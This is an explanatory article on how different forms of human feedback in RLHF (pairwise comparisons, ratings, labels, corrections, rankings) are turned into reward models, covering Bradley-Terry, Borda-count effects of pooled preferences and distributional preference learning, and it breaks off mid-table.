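# Comparisons, ratings, labels and corrections in RLHF: what each form of feedback can and cannot capture

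## How human feedback becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of what the systems produce. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to increase that number. The rule is easy to write for an Atari game, which already has a score. Nobody knows how to write one for a clear explanation or a kind reply, but most people can recognise these when they see them. In RLHF, people therefore judge samples of the system's output, a program fits a reward function to their judgments, and the system then trains on that function.

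A person can judge outputs by picking the better of two, or by rating, labeling or correcting a single one. Later stages of training have access only to the record of that judgment, so they can't use anything that the form of feedback leaves out.

### The three steps

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule for producing outputs. A chatbot's policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt.

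First, the policy produces outputs, and people called annotators judge them. Casper and colleagues write each piece of feedback as a function of the person, the outputs shown and some random noise. They also assume that the person's wishes fit an underlying reward function, though they later criticise this at length. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and collected their judgments of answers to about 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

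The second step produces the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. This model is needed because trial-and-error learning requires far more judgments than people can supply. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which described the system that set the pattern for later work, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people about less than 1% of what the system did and used the reward model to score everything.

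Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make a loss, a measure of its disagreement with the annotators, as small as possible. The loss depends on the form of the feedback. Suppose an annotator prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x. The usual loss for that pair is

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference of scores into a probability. The loss is close to zero when the preferred answer scores much higher and large when it scores much lower. For numerical ratings, the simplest loss is the squared gap between the number the model predicts and the number the annotator gave.

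In the third step the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average of

r(x, y) − λ · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

Here π is the policy and π₀ is the model it started from. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy makes an answer more likely than the starting model did. The coefficient λ, which Ouyang and colleagues write as β, sets the weight of the penalty. A reward model is fitted to a limited sample of judgments, and optimising hard against it pushes the policy towards outputs that it scores wrongly. Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, language models often produce nonsensical text. Developers usually repeat the three steps with fresh outputs from the latest policy.

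### Three answers about painkillers

One small case is enough to compare the forms of feedback. A user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take two common painkillers together. Answer A is correct and curt. Answer B is warm and clear but gives one wrong dose. Answer C is correct, long and heavily hedged. Suppose the annotator notices the wrong dose, thinks it could hurt someone, and finds C a little tiresome to read. The four formats would then record something like this:

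| Format | What the annotator does | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better answer in each pair | A over B, A over C, C over B |
| Scalar rating | Gives each answer a number from 1 to 7 | A: 6, B: 2, C: 5 |
| Label | Sorts each answer into "accurate" or "contains an error" | A: accurate, B: contains an error, C: accurate |
| Correction | Rewrites B with the right dose | B and the new version B′, with B′ as the improvement |

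Only the correction shows where B went wrong. The labels give a general reason for B's failure, but they don't distinguish A from C, although the annotator prefers A. The ratings show how A, B and C rank and give some indication of how far apart they are. The comparisons show only the ranking, so they don't record that B was pleasant to read.

### Order, size and what data can settle

Ordinal information gives an order, and cardinal information also gives the size of the differences. Two annotators might both rank the answers A, then C, then B. If they could state their true values, the first might give A 10, C 9 and B 0, because only the wrong dose bothers her. The second, who strongly dislikes hedging, might give A 10, C 1 and B 0. If both always choose the answer they value more, their comparisons are identical even though their opinions of C are nearly opposite.

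This difference affects the policy. If training reaches the maximum of the expression in the third step, each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/λ ). Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give A or C, and λ is 1. With the first annotator's values as rewards, the trained policy gives A about 2.7 times as often as C. With the second annotator's values, the ratio is about 8,100. Both policies respect the same order, but users would still see plenty of long, hedged answers from the first and almost none from the second. So a learner (the algorithm that interprets the feedback) that has only an order must get the sizes of the reward differences from another source.

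Whether a form of feedback can capture a quantity depends on whether the quantity is identified, meaning that unlimited data of that kind would determine it. To show that a quantity is not identified, it is enough to find two reward functions that imply different values for it, even though each possible record is as likely under one as under the other. No amount of data could then distinguish the two functions.

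Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the reward. The loss for comparisons contains only the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), so adding 100 to the reward of every answer leaves it unchanged. The added constant can even differ between prompts, since annotators compare answers to the same prompt. Developers therefore fix the level by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to average zero, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs until answers written by the contractors scored zero on average. The choice is harmless for training the policy, because a constant shared by all the answers to a prompt cancels out of their relative probabilities. The level does matter for deciding whether A, B or C is good enough to send. Comparisons among the three cannot settle that, but a rating or a label gives some evidence.

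What feedback reveals about reward depends on the learner's assumptions as well as the data. An annotator who never makes mistakes picks A over B every time, whether the gap in reward is 1 or 10, so the choices don't show how large the gap is. If annotators make more mistakes on close pairs, and the learner assumes a particular link between the gap and the error rate, as the Bradley-Terry model does, the gap can be inferred from how often they choose each response. That inference is only as good as the assumption. More generally, Casper and colleagues point out that many reward functions can fit the same feedback even with infinite data.

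### Feedback as a choice from a set

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a common theory of how robots can learn from forms of feedback as different as comparisons, ratings, labels and corrections. They treat each piece of feedback as an option that the person chose from a set, and they assume that people tend to choose options with higher reward.

The description has three parts. The choice set C contains everything the person could have chosen. The grounding function ψ translates each option into something that has a reward. It is necessary because a push on a robot's arm has no reward in itself, while the motion that results from the push does. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. It has no connection with the drift penalty that Ouyang and colleagues write with the same letter. The probability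 of choosing option c is then

P(c | θ, C) = exp( β · r(ψ(c)) ) / Σ exp( β · r(ψ(c′)) ),

where θ stands for the parameters of the reward function r and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. When an option grounds to several possible outputs, their average reward takes the place of r(ψ(c)). Physicists and economists know this shape as a Boltzmann or softmax distribution. Jeon and colleagues derive it from a modest premise: the person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, and nothing else about the person is known. A wider margin means a lower β.

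Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 0. An annotator comparing them picks A 55% of the time with β = 0.1, 88% of the time with β = 1, and almost always with β = 5. As β grows without limit, her choice of A becomes a hard constraint that A's reward is at least as high as B's. Only the product of β and the reward enters the formula, so doubling every reward and halving β changes no probability. We therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether an annotator is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

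The choice set matters just as much. If the annotator picks the best of all three answers, still with β = 1, the probability of choosing A falls from 88% to 67%, so the same choice carries a different weight as evidence.

The learner uses Bayes' rule with the formula to infer the reward from the choice. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and multiplies that by the probability the candidate gave to the observed choice. For example, suppose there are only two candidates, which start out equally likely. The first rewards accuracy, with the values above, and the second rewards warmth, with 0 for A, 1 for C and 2 for B. After the annotator picks A over B, the probability of the accuracy candidate rises to 88%. After she also picks C over B, it rises to 95%. The second choice could have been a correction or a label instead, since different kinds of evidence multiply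 in the same way if they are independent given the reward. Being able to combine feedback this way is much of the formalism's appeal, but Casper and colleagues warn that such combinations are sensitive to the assumptions about how people choose.

The four formats fit the scheme as follows:

- A comparison of A and B is a choice from the set {A, B}, and each option grounds to itself.
- A rating of B is a choice from the numbers 1 to 7, and each number grounds to the level of quality that the annotator has in mind for it.
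- A label for B is a choice from the categories on the form, and each category grounds to the kind of answer that the annotator would put there.
- A correction of B is a choice from all the rewrites the annotator could have made, and each rewrite grounds to the text it produces.

The formula needs a small change for ratings and labels. Jeon and colleagues cover comparisons, corrections and a two-button scheme of reward and punishment, but not seven-point scales or lists of categories. An annotator who followed the formula literally would always choose the rating associated with the best answers, and so would give every answer a 7. For ratings and labels, the exponent has to measure how well an option describes the answer rather than how good the option is.

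The learner can observe some of these sets more fully than others. For a comparison, it observes the whole set, because the developer chose both answers. For a rating, it observes the seven numbers but has to infer the standards behind them. Jeon and colleagues note a similar gap in reward and punishment. Experiments had found that people reward a robot for doing better than they expected, so a punishment depends on how the robot's behaviour compares with what the person expected, which the learner may never observe.

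The list of labels is known, but the annotator may be thinking of a category that is not on it, such as "fine apart from one number". In that case, the learner uses the wrong choice set and can misinterpret the label she settles for.

With a correction, nearly the whole set of options is hidden, so the learner has to assume what it contains. On a cautious reading, the set has two members, the original B and the rewritten B′, and the correction is a single comparison. Jeon and colleagues call this kind of feedback an "improvement". On a bolder reading, the annotator preferred B′ to every other rewrite she might have produced, including one with the right dose and no friendly opening. Her leaving the opening alone is then evidence that she likes it. The bolder reading gets much more information from one edit, but perhaps she was in a hurry and only considered changing the dose. Jeon and colleagues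 note that, in general, a hidden set lets the person search among options that nobody could list for her, but the learner may be wrong about what the set contains.

### From button presses to ranked answers

Early work often used numerical feedback. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), people watched a program play Tetris and sent it positive or negative signals, which were its only reward. The program fitted a model of these signals and at each turn made the move with the highest predicted approval. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines, while the best self-taught programs cleared five or none at that stage, though some of those went on to clear hundreds of thousands after a few thousand games. Knox and Stone also noted that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, so the same signal means different things early and late in training. This remains a problem for numerical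 feedback.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that two groups independently introduced learning from preferences between behaviours in 2011, and that the name RLHF came a decade later. Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with deep neural networks. Their annotators watched two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Each judgment took three to five seconds on average. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 judgments nearly matched training on the true reward. With 900 judgments, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task that had no reward function. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than scores.

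Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to a general-purpose language model and collected comparisons faster. Each contractor ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and each ranking gave between 6 pairs (for four answers) and 36 (for nine). People preferred the answers of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Contractors also gave answers an overall rating from 1 to 7 and yes-or-no labels, such as whether an answer made up facts. Ouyang and colleagues used these ratings and labels to evaluate the models and trained the reward model on the rankings.

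### The formats in use in 2025 and 2026

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) observes that pairwise preferences have become so common that people often take RLHF to mean reinforcement learning from human preferences. According to Lambert's 2026 course lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone who trains on human preferences still uses pairs, each reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer, and treats ratings as supplementary. This reduction can discard how strongly an annotator preferred one answer, which annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude recorded on an eight-point scale from "A far better" to "B far better". Many products also collect a thumbs up or down on single answers, and methods exist for training on these, but Lambert finds that alternatives to pairs are rarely used extensively.

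Some pipelines use comparisons without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls a standard alternative for models with openly available weights, adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs.

The larger change is that people no longer do all the judging. For mathematics and programming, developers now often use verifiable rewards, where a program rather than an annotator checks the answer against a known solution or runs the code against tests. Lambert describes a hybrid in which software builds the preference pairs, for example by ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. This reduces the need for human labels and makes the result depend on the quality of the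 principles.

A third way of producing rewards has spread for open-ended questions, which have no answer key. Someone writes a rubric, which lists explicit criteria for a good answer. An AI judge assesses each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists this as a separate method alongside RLHF and verifiable rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) attributes its appeal to the weaknesses of the other two. Reward models trained on preferences apply almost anywhere, but they need preference data and it can be hard to tell what they reward. Automatic checks are reliable but work only where a program can check the outcome.

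The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has publicly gone further than most in reducing its reliance on human annotation. According to its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rule-based checks and test cases cover the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model trained on extensive human annotation and had the policy itself act as judge, guided by rubrics and only a small, varied set of human annotations. The report says this improved performance. This is one laboratory's account of its own system, and it is hard to establish how many others have done the same. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of modern training, and very few open models are released with their human data.

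People still contribute to these systems, though often at an earlier stage. *C2* (2026) notes that most rubric-based methods take their rubrics from human annotators or proprietary models. For the painkiller question, the criteria might be that every dose is right, the answer comes in the first sentence and the tone is friendly. The judge, an AI annotator, labels each criterion yes or no. Answer A fails on tone, B on the dose and C perhaps on the first sentence, so with equal weights all three would earn the same reward.

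## Pairwise comparisons

A pairwise comparison records which of two answers, y₁ and y₂, an annotator prefers for a prompt x. The dataset stores the prompt, the chosen answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Nearly all reward models trained on comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model to link choices to rewards. Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Zermelo gave each player in a tournament a positive "playing strength", and a player's chance of winning a game is that player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 2 in 60% of games.

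In RLHF the answers to a prompt are the players, and the reward is the logarithm of the strength:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / ( exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ).

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring y₁ equal the difference between the rewards. Jeon and colleagues' choice formula reduces to this for two options and β = 1.

The loss given earlier for a single pair follows from this formula. If the judgments are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into something to minimise:

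L = −Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

Minimising L means finding the rewards under which the observed choices are most probable.

Suppose annotators compare answers A and B 100 times and prefer A 60 times. Let d be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The average loss is −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d). Its slope is σ(d) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The loss is 0.673 at that point, 0.693 if the reward model gives the answers equal rewards (d = 0), and 0.713 if it overstates the gap (d = 1).

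Now suppose B also beats a third answer, C, in 60% of judgments. The reward gaps add, so A's reward is 0.81 above C's, and the model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. But if annotators chose A over C only 60% of the time, or preferred C, no set of rewards would fit all three pairs. Fang and colleagues note that n answers have n(n−1)/2 preference probabilities, while the model has only n−1 free numbers to match them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that when the model is wrong, the target of training is the set of Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

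### What unlimited comparisons would determine

Comparisons cannot determine each prompt's overall reward level, even if the model is exactly right and the data are unlimited. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) treats reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt as equivalent.

Reading the scores as grades is therefore a mistake. Suppose annotators compare answer B from the painkiller example, which has one wrong dose, with an answer that has two. B wins every time, and the record is the same as if an excellent answer had beaten a good one. A reward model might then give B a score of 3 and a sound answer to a tax question a score of 1, though nothing in the comparisons supports ranking B above the tax answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends evaluating such a model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces downstream,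 and advises against treating its raw score as an absolute utility.

Estimating the reward gap between two answers also requires a chain of comparisons connecting them. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but neither A nor B with C or D, adding 10 to the rewards of both C and D leaves the fit unchanged. Answers to different prompts are disconnected in the same way, which is why each prompt has its own constant. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for comparing answers to different prompts, which in principle would leave a single constant for the whole dataset. However, annotators need a common standard to judge whether an answer about taxes is better than one about painkillers, and comparisons were appealing partly because they avoided the need for such a standard.

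The gaps themselves come in units of the annotators' noise. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model from a simple story. Each answer has a true value v, each annotator misjudges it by some amount, and the annotator picks whichever answer then seems better. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, with the same spread s for every answer, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( (v₁ − v₂)/s ).

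Here 1/s serves as the rationality coefficient β, and the fitted gap is the true gap divided by s. Suppose the true gap is 2 both for a question about drug doses, where s is 1, and for a request for a poem, where s is 4. Annotators pick the better answer 88% of the time for the doses and 62% for the poem, and the fitted gaps are 2 and 0.5. With λ = 1 and a starting model that favours neither answer, the trained policy gives the better dose answer 7.4 times as often as the worse one, but the better poem only 1.6 times as often. The reward now mixes how good an answer is with how reliably people can tell, though one could defend this as sensible caution about noisy judgments.

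The gap inferred from a preference rate also depends on the assumed distribution of the noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which uses a logistic curve, a 99% preference implies a gap about 11 times as large as a 60% preference does. If the errors are normally distributed, as in Thurstone's 1927 model, the ratio is about 9. Sun and colleagues say the logistic curve is popular because it fits data better and is mathematically convenient.

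If A always beats B, no finite reward gap d minimizes the loss. The average loss is −log σ(d), which is 0.049 at d = 3 and 0.007 at d = 5, and it keeps falling as d grows. Fang and colleagues cite the exact condition for finite estimates, which Ford proved in 1957: however one divides the answers into two groups, each group must contain an answer that beat something in the other at least once. A common fix is to add a penalty on large rewards, but then the gap depends on the strength of the penalty. The fitted gap for a unanimous pair is 2.1 with a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared rewards, and 3.9 with a penalty a tenth as strong.

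### One judgment per pair

Sun and colleagues note that a reward-modelling dataset typically has N/2 comparisons for N answers, so each answer appears once. Estimating N separate scores would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from rival chatbots. It had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 chatbots, and the average chatbot took part in more than 26,000.

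When 60% of annotators prefer A to B, a single judgment records only a win for A or a win for B, so it cannot show the 60% rate. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of an estimated preference rate as p(1−p)/m, where p is the true rate and m is the number of randomly sampled annotators. For p = 0.6, the standard error is 49 percentage points with one annotator, and reducing it to 5 takes 96 annotators. Even then, estimates one standard error below and above the true rate, 55% and 65%, correspond to Bradley–Terry reward gaps of 0.20 and 0.62.

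The reward model avoids this problem by representing each answer as a list of numerical features and fitting a single function to all prompts at once. A choice between two answers therefore also affects the estimates for similar pairs, and the estimated reward gap between A and B comes mostly from other people's choices between other answers. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way can learn the preference probabilities as the data grow, provided the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the features.

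Fitting one reward to the pooled comparisons of many annotators can produce a reward that ranks two answers in the opposite order from every annotator. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a theorem by Ge and colleagues for rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features. The same weights apply to every pair, so fitting many other comparisons well can outweigh fitting a unanimous one.

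### Effort and agreement

The usual case for comparisons is that people find them easy. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) gives the example of tuning a car's suspension, where people can say which of two set-ups rides better, though nobody can write down a formula for comfort. Annotators also don't have to agree on a scale, so a strict one and a lenient one can make identical comparisons even if they would never give the same marks.

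Annotators often disagree even when they make comparisons, which suggests that the lack of an agreed scale is not the main cause of inconsistency. Casper and colleagues collected figures from three language-model projects and found agreement of 63% to 77%, between annotators or between annotators and researchers, where random choices would give 50%. If every annotator independently picked the more popular answer with the same probability on every pair, that probability would be roughly 76% to 87%, and about an eighth to a quarter of judgments would go against the majority.

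These agreement rates are hard to interpret. Both answers often come from the same policy, and if they are about equally good, even careful annotators will disagree. The rates also don't separate slips from real differences of opinion. An annotator who cares most about tone and one who cares most about accuracy will disagree about which answer is better however carefully they read, and replacing ratings with comparisons doesn't change that. I would say only that comparisons carry a usable but noisy signal. Testing whether they are more consistent than ratings requires having people judge the same outputs in both formats.

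### A value that most annotators overlook

Casper and colleagues give a small example in which most comparisons favour the less valuable option. Annotators always score option A as 1. They score option B as 10 in the 40% of cases where they recognise its value, and as 0 in the rest. B might be an answer with a valuable warning near the end that most readers skip.

Annotators notice B's value 40% of the time. B wins those comparisons and A wins the other 60%, so the fitted gap is the 0.41 computed above, in A's favour. However, the values that annotators see average 1 for A and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for B. If B's value is present every time, B is worth 10, and even the average of 4 is too low.

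Raising B's value from 10 to 1,000 does not change the comparisons, which depend only on the share of annotators who notice. The preference flips once that share passes 50%. Casper and colleagues conclude that comparisons lead to policies with high median rather than high average performance. Optimising harder, by lowering λ, makes the error worse. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the trained policy gives A 60% of the time with λ = 1 and 98% of the time with λ = 0.1.

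*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies inattention more generally. If annotators pay more attention to some pairs than to others, the log-odds for A over B and B over C usually no longer sum to the log-odds for A over C, and no reward function fits them exactly. This misfit can be detected in the data. But if annotators have a steady habit when not reading closely, such as favouring familiar formats or concise answers, their choices can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, even though the order is reversed for any pair in which the habit outweighs the quality they took in. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the reward reflects considered judgment.

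### Hidden context and the Borda count

In the example, the reward model receives the answer but no information about whether the annotator noticed its value. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects the annotator's judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the annotator is, which instructions applied and random lapses. They write the value of an answer a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, and ask what happens when a learner pools comparisons made under many values of z.

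The fitted rewards provably rank answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that here amounts to an answer's chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each answer's reward is zero. That slope is the difference between the answer's predicted and actual win rates, averaged over its rivals, so the fit must reproduce every answer's average win rate. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance against any given rival, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

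Suppose a user asks how vaccines work, and the policy produces a plain answer, a technical answer and a mixed one. Sixty percent of the annotators are beginners, who get a great deal from the plain answer and little from the others. The other 40% are specialists. Everyone always picks the answer they value more.

| Answer | Value to beginners (60%) | Value to specialists (40%) | Average value | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
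|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 60% | 1.24 |
| Mixed | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 70% | 1.55 |
| Technical | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 20% | 0 |

The plain answer has by far the highest average value, and it beats each of the others 60% to 40%. The mixed answer still gets the highest reward, because everyone prefers it to the technical one. The fitted model predicts that the mixed answer beats the plain one 58% of the time and the technical one 82% of the time. The true figures are 40% and 100%. Both pairs average 70%, and the fit only has to match the average.

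So the Borda count can differ from the majority preference as well as from average utility. In other cases it matches the majority preference at a minority's expense. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled comparisons makes the chatbot leave out the grant, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

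The Borda count is equivalent to replacing an answer's value in each hidden context with its percentile among all the answers, then averaging the percentiles across contexts. The beginners' 10 therefore counts only as a first place, and how far it exceeds the other values is lost. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this loss can also be a protection, since a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

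The Borda order does match the order of average utilities when hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every answer, independently. Ordinary carelessness may roughly meet this condition. The 1-versus-10 example does not, because only B's value varies. They prove that, in general, no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, however many it has. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar impossibility result for anonymous comparisons.

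Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the beginners falsely claimed to prefer the technical answer to the mixed one, the mixed answer's average win rate would fall to 40%, and the plain answer would come first.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single score. In the simpler version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the loss when an annotator prefers a to b is

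−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version spreads probability over a fixed list of values. A wide spread is a sign that something outside the reward model's input affects how people judge the answer.

The researchers tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which criterion applied to each pair. The researchers used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, to count how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. They also measured how often each model's scores matched annotators' judgments about which answer was more helpful.

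| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over listed values, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored by its 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain came from scoring each answer by a pessimistic estimate, the 1st percentile of its learned distribution, and not from learning the distribution alone. This estimate penalises replies that one criterion favours and the other condemns. When the distribution was represented by a mean and standard deviation, the same step cut the rate from 30.5% to 20.3% and lowered accuracy by two points. The method also detected the mixture without being given any information about it. The answers themselves explained 0.53 of the variation in value in the combined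 data, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 in the separate halves.

This is decent evidence that the spread contains useful information, although the test covered only reward models, not policies trained on them. Pessimism suits hidden harms better than hidden benefits. In the vaccine example it would favour the mixed answer, whose worst value is 2, over the plain one, whose worst value is 1, and in the 1-versus-10 example it would favour A. The impossibility result still applies to the method, and Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of when the learned distributions are accurate.

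### Later results on pooling

In 2025 and 2026, researchers extended the Borda result and studied how much it matters. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case in which the hidden context is the question rather than the annotator. One strategy has the highest total utility but is not the best on any question, and the Borda count does not select it.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They assume that every user assigns each answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model with rationality coefficient β. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2. With β = 5, a user picks a perfect answer over a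 worthless one 99.3% of the time, yet any method may achieve only about 40% of the best achievable average utility. For standard RLHF without a drift penalty, distortion lies between roughly β and a multiple of β². If the policy must also stay close to its starting model, distortion can grow exponentially with β. These are worst-case bounds, and typical losses may be much smaller.

One person's error rate when comparing two responses indicates how large the gap between them is. Pooling comparisons from many people loses this information, because a 60% preference could come from people who each waver or from two groups with firm, opposite preferences.

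An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does not fit a scalar reward. It searches for the policy that does best in head-to-head comparisons against its strongest rival, and it reaches the β/2 bound with or without the constraint. When one answer beats every other by a majority, the unconstrained version always gives that answer. It would choose the plain explanation of vaccines, but it would also choose A over B in the 1-versus-10 example and leave out the Pell Grant. The method corrects the departure from majority preference but does nothing for values that only a minority sees.

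A preprocessing step that looks like routine cleaning can also change which answer comes first. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. This produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. The plain answer wins two, the mixed answer one and the technical answer none, so the plain answer comes first.

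Rewards also depend on which other answers are in the pool. Without the technical answer, the plain one would beat the mixed one by 60% to 40% and get the higher reward. With three near-copies of the technical answer, the mixed answer's average win rate would rise from 70% to 85%. Language models often produce near-copies, so rewards can depend on how many times the policy happened to reword the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many similar ones in the pool, though someone has to decide when two answers count as similar.

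The comparison with elections has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig that an election has a short, fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast number of possible outputs that are related to each other, and the model changes as developers collect data. The Borda theorem also describes the result of minimizing the standard loss with unlimited comparisons and a free choice of reward for every answer. A real reward model may rank an answer higher or lower than the theorem predicts.

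Developers can easily keep some of the lost information by recording which judgments came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out the mix of preference types in the population, but one is not. In the vaccine example, the developer could use this record to see that one group puts the plain answer first and another puts it last, and then decide how to weigh the two groups.

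## Rankings and best-of-k choices

An annotator who has read k answers to a prompt can give more information than a comparison of two answers would. A full ranking orders all k answers from best to worst, while a best-of-k choice picks the best one and leaves the others unordered.

In best-of-n sampling, a program generates n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Despite its similar name, it is not a form of feedback. No person judges the answers, so the developer learns nothing new about people's preferences.

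### The Plackett-Luce model

Learners usually interpret both forms with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. For a best-of-k choice, the model is Jeon and colleagues' choice formula with β = 1:

P(yᵢ is best) = exp(r(x, yᵢ)) / ( exp(r(x, y₁)) + … + exp(r(x, yₖ)) ).

For a full ranking, the model treats the annotator as picking the best of all k answers, then the best of the remaining k − 1, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of these choices:

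P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ yₖ) = ∏ᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ)) / ( exp(r(x, yᵢ)) + … + exp(r(x, yₖ)) ).

With k = 2, the last factor is 1 because only one answer remains. The first factor has two terms in its denominator and is the Bradley-Terry formula.

In the earlier painkiller example, the rewards were 2 for A, 1 for C and 0 for B. With these rewards, the annotator picks A first with probability 67%, as before, and then picks C over B with probability 73%. Multiplying the two gives the ranking A, C, B a probability of 49%.

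If the model is right, unlimited best-of-k choices determine the same reward gaps as unlimited rankings. Annotators in this example would pick A, C and B about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, and the logarithm of the ratio of two shares is the reward gap between those answers. Rankings supply the same information with fewer prompts. However, choices reveal less than rankings when an annotator never makes mistakes. She picks A every time, so her choices never show whether C is better than B, but a single ranking does.

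### What one response records

Four answers form six pairs. A full ranking determines the preference in all six, while a best-of-four choice determines it only in the three pairs that include the chosen answer. An annotator's response with m possible values carries at most log₂ m bits of information.

| Response to four answers | Possible responses | Most bits | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two of them | 2 | 1 | 1 of 6 |
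| Best | 4 | 2 | 3 of 6 |
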